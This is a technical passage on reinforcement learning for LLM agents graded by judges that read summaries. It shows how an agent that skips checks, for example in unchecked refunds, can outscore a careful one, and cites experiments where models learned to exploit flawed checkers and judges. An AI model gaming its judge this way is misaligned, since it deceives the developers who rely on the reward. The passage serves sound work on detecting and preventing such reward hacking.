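Suppose the refund agent has two strategies. One checks eligibility before paying but makes other mistakes, so it succeeds half the time and earns an average reward of 0.50. The other never checks, which makes every run a failure, but the summaries show only that the agent processed the refund, and the judge passes 80% of them, for an average reward of 0.80. If GRPO samples both equally often, the overall average is 0.65, so training makes unchecked refunds more common and careful ones rarer. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the agent occasionally skips the check.

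The careful strategy would have to succeed in more than 93% of runs to earn more than 0.80. If a summary that omits the fault looks just like the summary of a successful run, a failure that summaries omit a share q of the time earns an average of u + (t − u)q, which is the earlier formula with q in place of the success rate p. A strategy that always fails, but whose failures are omitted from 93% of summaries, therefore earns the same average reward as one that succeeds in 93% of runs.

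An omission in a summary is much less dangerous if it happens less often. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments with a checker deliberately flawed to accept wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound one. When a flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

Models can also learn to exploit flaws in a judge that nobody planted. One judge tended to accept phrases that introduce an argument, and 94% of the outputs of the model trained with it became "Thought Process:". Another judge accepted empty answers, and 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into producing empty answers. None of these experiments used a summarizer, so they are indirect evidence about pipelines that do. An agent could also exploit the summarizer, for example by wording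 its final message so that the summary repeats a false claim. Li's randomized test found no such effect, but its judges could read the work itself.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce false passes by giving the judge every screenshot, leaving out the agent's own responses and asking for several verdicts. They accept a run if most verdicts are positive or, under a stricter rule, only if all are. The table applies both rules to the refund example, with three independent summaries and verdicts for each run.

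| Rule for a pass | Reward for the careful strategy | Reward for unchecked refunds |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| At least two of three | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.51 |

A majority vote makes the problem worse. Repeated voting pushes any pass rate further from 50%, as Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) point out in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, so it raises the hidden failure's already high pass rate. Requiring all three verdicts to be passes helps somewhat, since the careful strategy would then need to succeed only about 83% of the time to earn more. But if all three verdicts were based on the same summary, they would share its omissions, and unchecked refunds would earn 0.57 instead of 0.51.

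A judge's verdict can still be a useful reward. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, Yang and colleagues' method raised the success rates of two agents by 14% and 63% in relative terms. Their judge had the screenshots, though, so this doesn't show that a summary would have been enough.

### Judge errors change with the agent

A developer might measure t and u before training and use them to correct later results. Rearranging the reward formula gives the true success rate:

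p = (pass rate − u) / (t − u)

This works only if t and u stay the same as the agent changes. Li and Ameur and colleagues both prove what happens otherwise. Written with the same letters, the error in the corrected success rate is:

[p × (change in t) + (1 − p) × (change in u)] / (old t − old u)

For example, suppose the agent succeeds half the time both before and after an update, but its failures become more convincing, so u rises from 0.15 to 0.25. The pass rate then rises from 50% to 55%, although the agent hasn't improved. The correction enlarges this false gain from 5 points to 7.1, because it divides by the value of t − u measured before the update, which was 0.7. If t − u had been only 0.2, the same 5-point rise would have become a false gain of 25 points.

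Ameur and colleagues' proof applies even if the judge isn't told which agent it is grading. If an agent produces longer runs or different kinds of failure, the judge's average error rates can change even though it would grade any given run the same way. These results are derived algebraically, so they establish how the errors carry over but not how large the errors are in practice.

Li measured the size of the changes with 35 public versions of a coding agent, whose true success rates on 250 software issues ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%. Depending on the version, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95.0% of the failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2.0% and 69.0%. The judges accepted more of the stronger versions' failures (the rank correlation with success rate averaged 0.82 over three judges). They also accepted more of the stronger versions' good patches, but by a smaller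 margin, so t − u shrank. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands.

Correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points and made 59 of 60 comparisons less accurate.

These measurements come from public releases, not successive checkpoints of one agent in training, and the judges read patches instead of summaries. They also don't prove that greater capability makes an agent's failures more convincing. But Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for a verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17% from a strong one.

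Judges can also be too harsh. In simulated retail conversations, Li compared agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude when the runs were graded by the final state of the database, but 17.8 points higher when GPT-6 Sol judged them. Claude often called a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the policy prohibits but the database check doesn't detect. Nearly a third of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful runs cited this rule. Training on such verdicts would probably have changed the agent's habits without making it complete more tasks. A summary would probably leave out a detail like this, so a judge that reads summaries could fail to ever enforce the rule.

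Ameur and colleagues' own measurements come from simulations with partly synthetic data. Correcting four agents' scores with one shared pair of error rates never produced the right ranking in 250 repetitions. Labelling a random sample of each agent's runs instead kept the largest bias under 0.3 percentage points.

They also quote an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which they did not rerun. In it, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of trajectories, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but if training leads an agent to take more steps, t could fall sharply even if the judge doesn't change.

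### Rechecking on fresh runs

A developer therefore has to recheck the pipeline during training, using runs from the current agent. Retesting the judge on the same old labelled runs shows whether the judge has changed, but it can't reveal a new kind of failure that the agent has learned since.

Testing a judge before training doesn't rule out reward hacking, where the agent learns to earn the reward without doing the task. *LiteGUI* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, acknowledges this limit, although its judge had 81% precision and 95% recall on high-quality trajectories in a held-out set. It gives the judge's score a weight of only 0.30 in the reward, with 0.60 for matching reference actions and 0.10 for format and length. This limits what the agent can gain from misleading the judge, but it requires suitable reference actions.

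In a summarize-then-judge pipeline, the most useful runs to recheck are those that passed, because they include the failures that training is reinforcing. People or a reliable program should label them from the full trajectory. If 14% of the passed runs are unchecked refunds, a random sample of 20 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are, the sample needs about 300 runs for the same chance, so frequent small checks can miss a hidden failure while it is still rare. Estimating t requires a separate sample of rejected runs.

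Labels from earlier checkpoints can't simply be added to new ones to make the sample larger. Ameur and colleagues provide a method for checking results repeatedly as labels arrive, but its guarantee holds only if the agent isn't updated. When a recheck finds a false pass, the developer can compare the trajectory with its summary. If the summary mentions the fault, the judge made the mistake, and a better summarizer won't help.

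### A summary that guides training without setting the reward

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use summaries in a less risky way in *What and When to Distill*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The environment determines whether each run succeeded, and the summary only helps decide which of the agent's actions should get the most credit or blame.

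In one version of the method, a judge reads the whole run and writes a short diagnosis. The judge must first state whether the run succeeded, then explain what went right or wrong, and end with the most useful lesson. A teacher model reads this diagnosis and estimates how likely each of the agent's actions was. If the run succeeded, training gives more weight to actions the teacher considers more likely than the agent did. If it failed, training gives a larger penalty to actions the teacher considers less likely than the agent did. The method limits these adjustments and phases them out during training.

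A false diagnosis therefore can't give a failed run the reward of a successful one, but it can assign credit or blame to the wrong action. It can also do some harm through a smaller part of the training objective, which pulls the agent directly towards the teacher's choices.

The table compares diagnoses from two judges with raw feedback.

| What the teacher receives | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
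|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Raw result of each action | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Raw later steps of the run and a successful run | 83.3% | 76.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis of the run | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6's diagnosis, with a successful run for reference | 89.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis of the run | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B's diagnosis, with a successful run for reference | 76.7% | 68.8% |

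Kimi-K2.6's diagnoses helped a great deal, but the raw result of each action helped slightly more than a diagnosis based only on the run. When a successful run was also available, the diagnosis helped more than long stretches of raw text. A 7-billion-parameter teacher may have trouble using long inputs, but the diagnosis also included the reasoning of a much stronger model.

Differences in Qwen's and Kimi's ability to analyse a run probably contributed at least as much to Qwen's worse diagnoses as its smaller context window did. Li, Lyu and colleagues think Qwen did worse because its 32,000-token window could cut off parts of the long WebShop runs, while Kimi's holds 256,000 tokens. But the window can't be the whole explanation, because without a reference run Qwen was 10.3 points behind Kimi on ALFWorld, where observations are short, compared with 8.9 points behind on WebShop.

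Some reward models score an agent's steps from summaries. *PRInTS* (2025) describes a reward model for information-seeking agents that updates a running summary after each step. In *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025), a model condenses the earlier screens and actions because long inputs might make the scores worse. But no published study appears to have compared training on rewards based on summaries with training on rewards based on full records. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same agent on the same tasks with the same judge, changing only whether the judge reads the full record or its summary, and then test both agents with a check that wasn't used in training.
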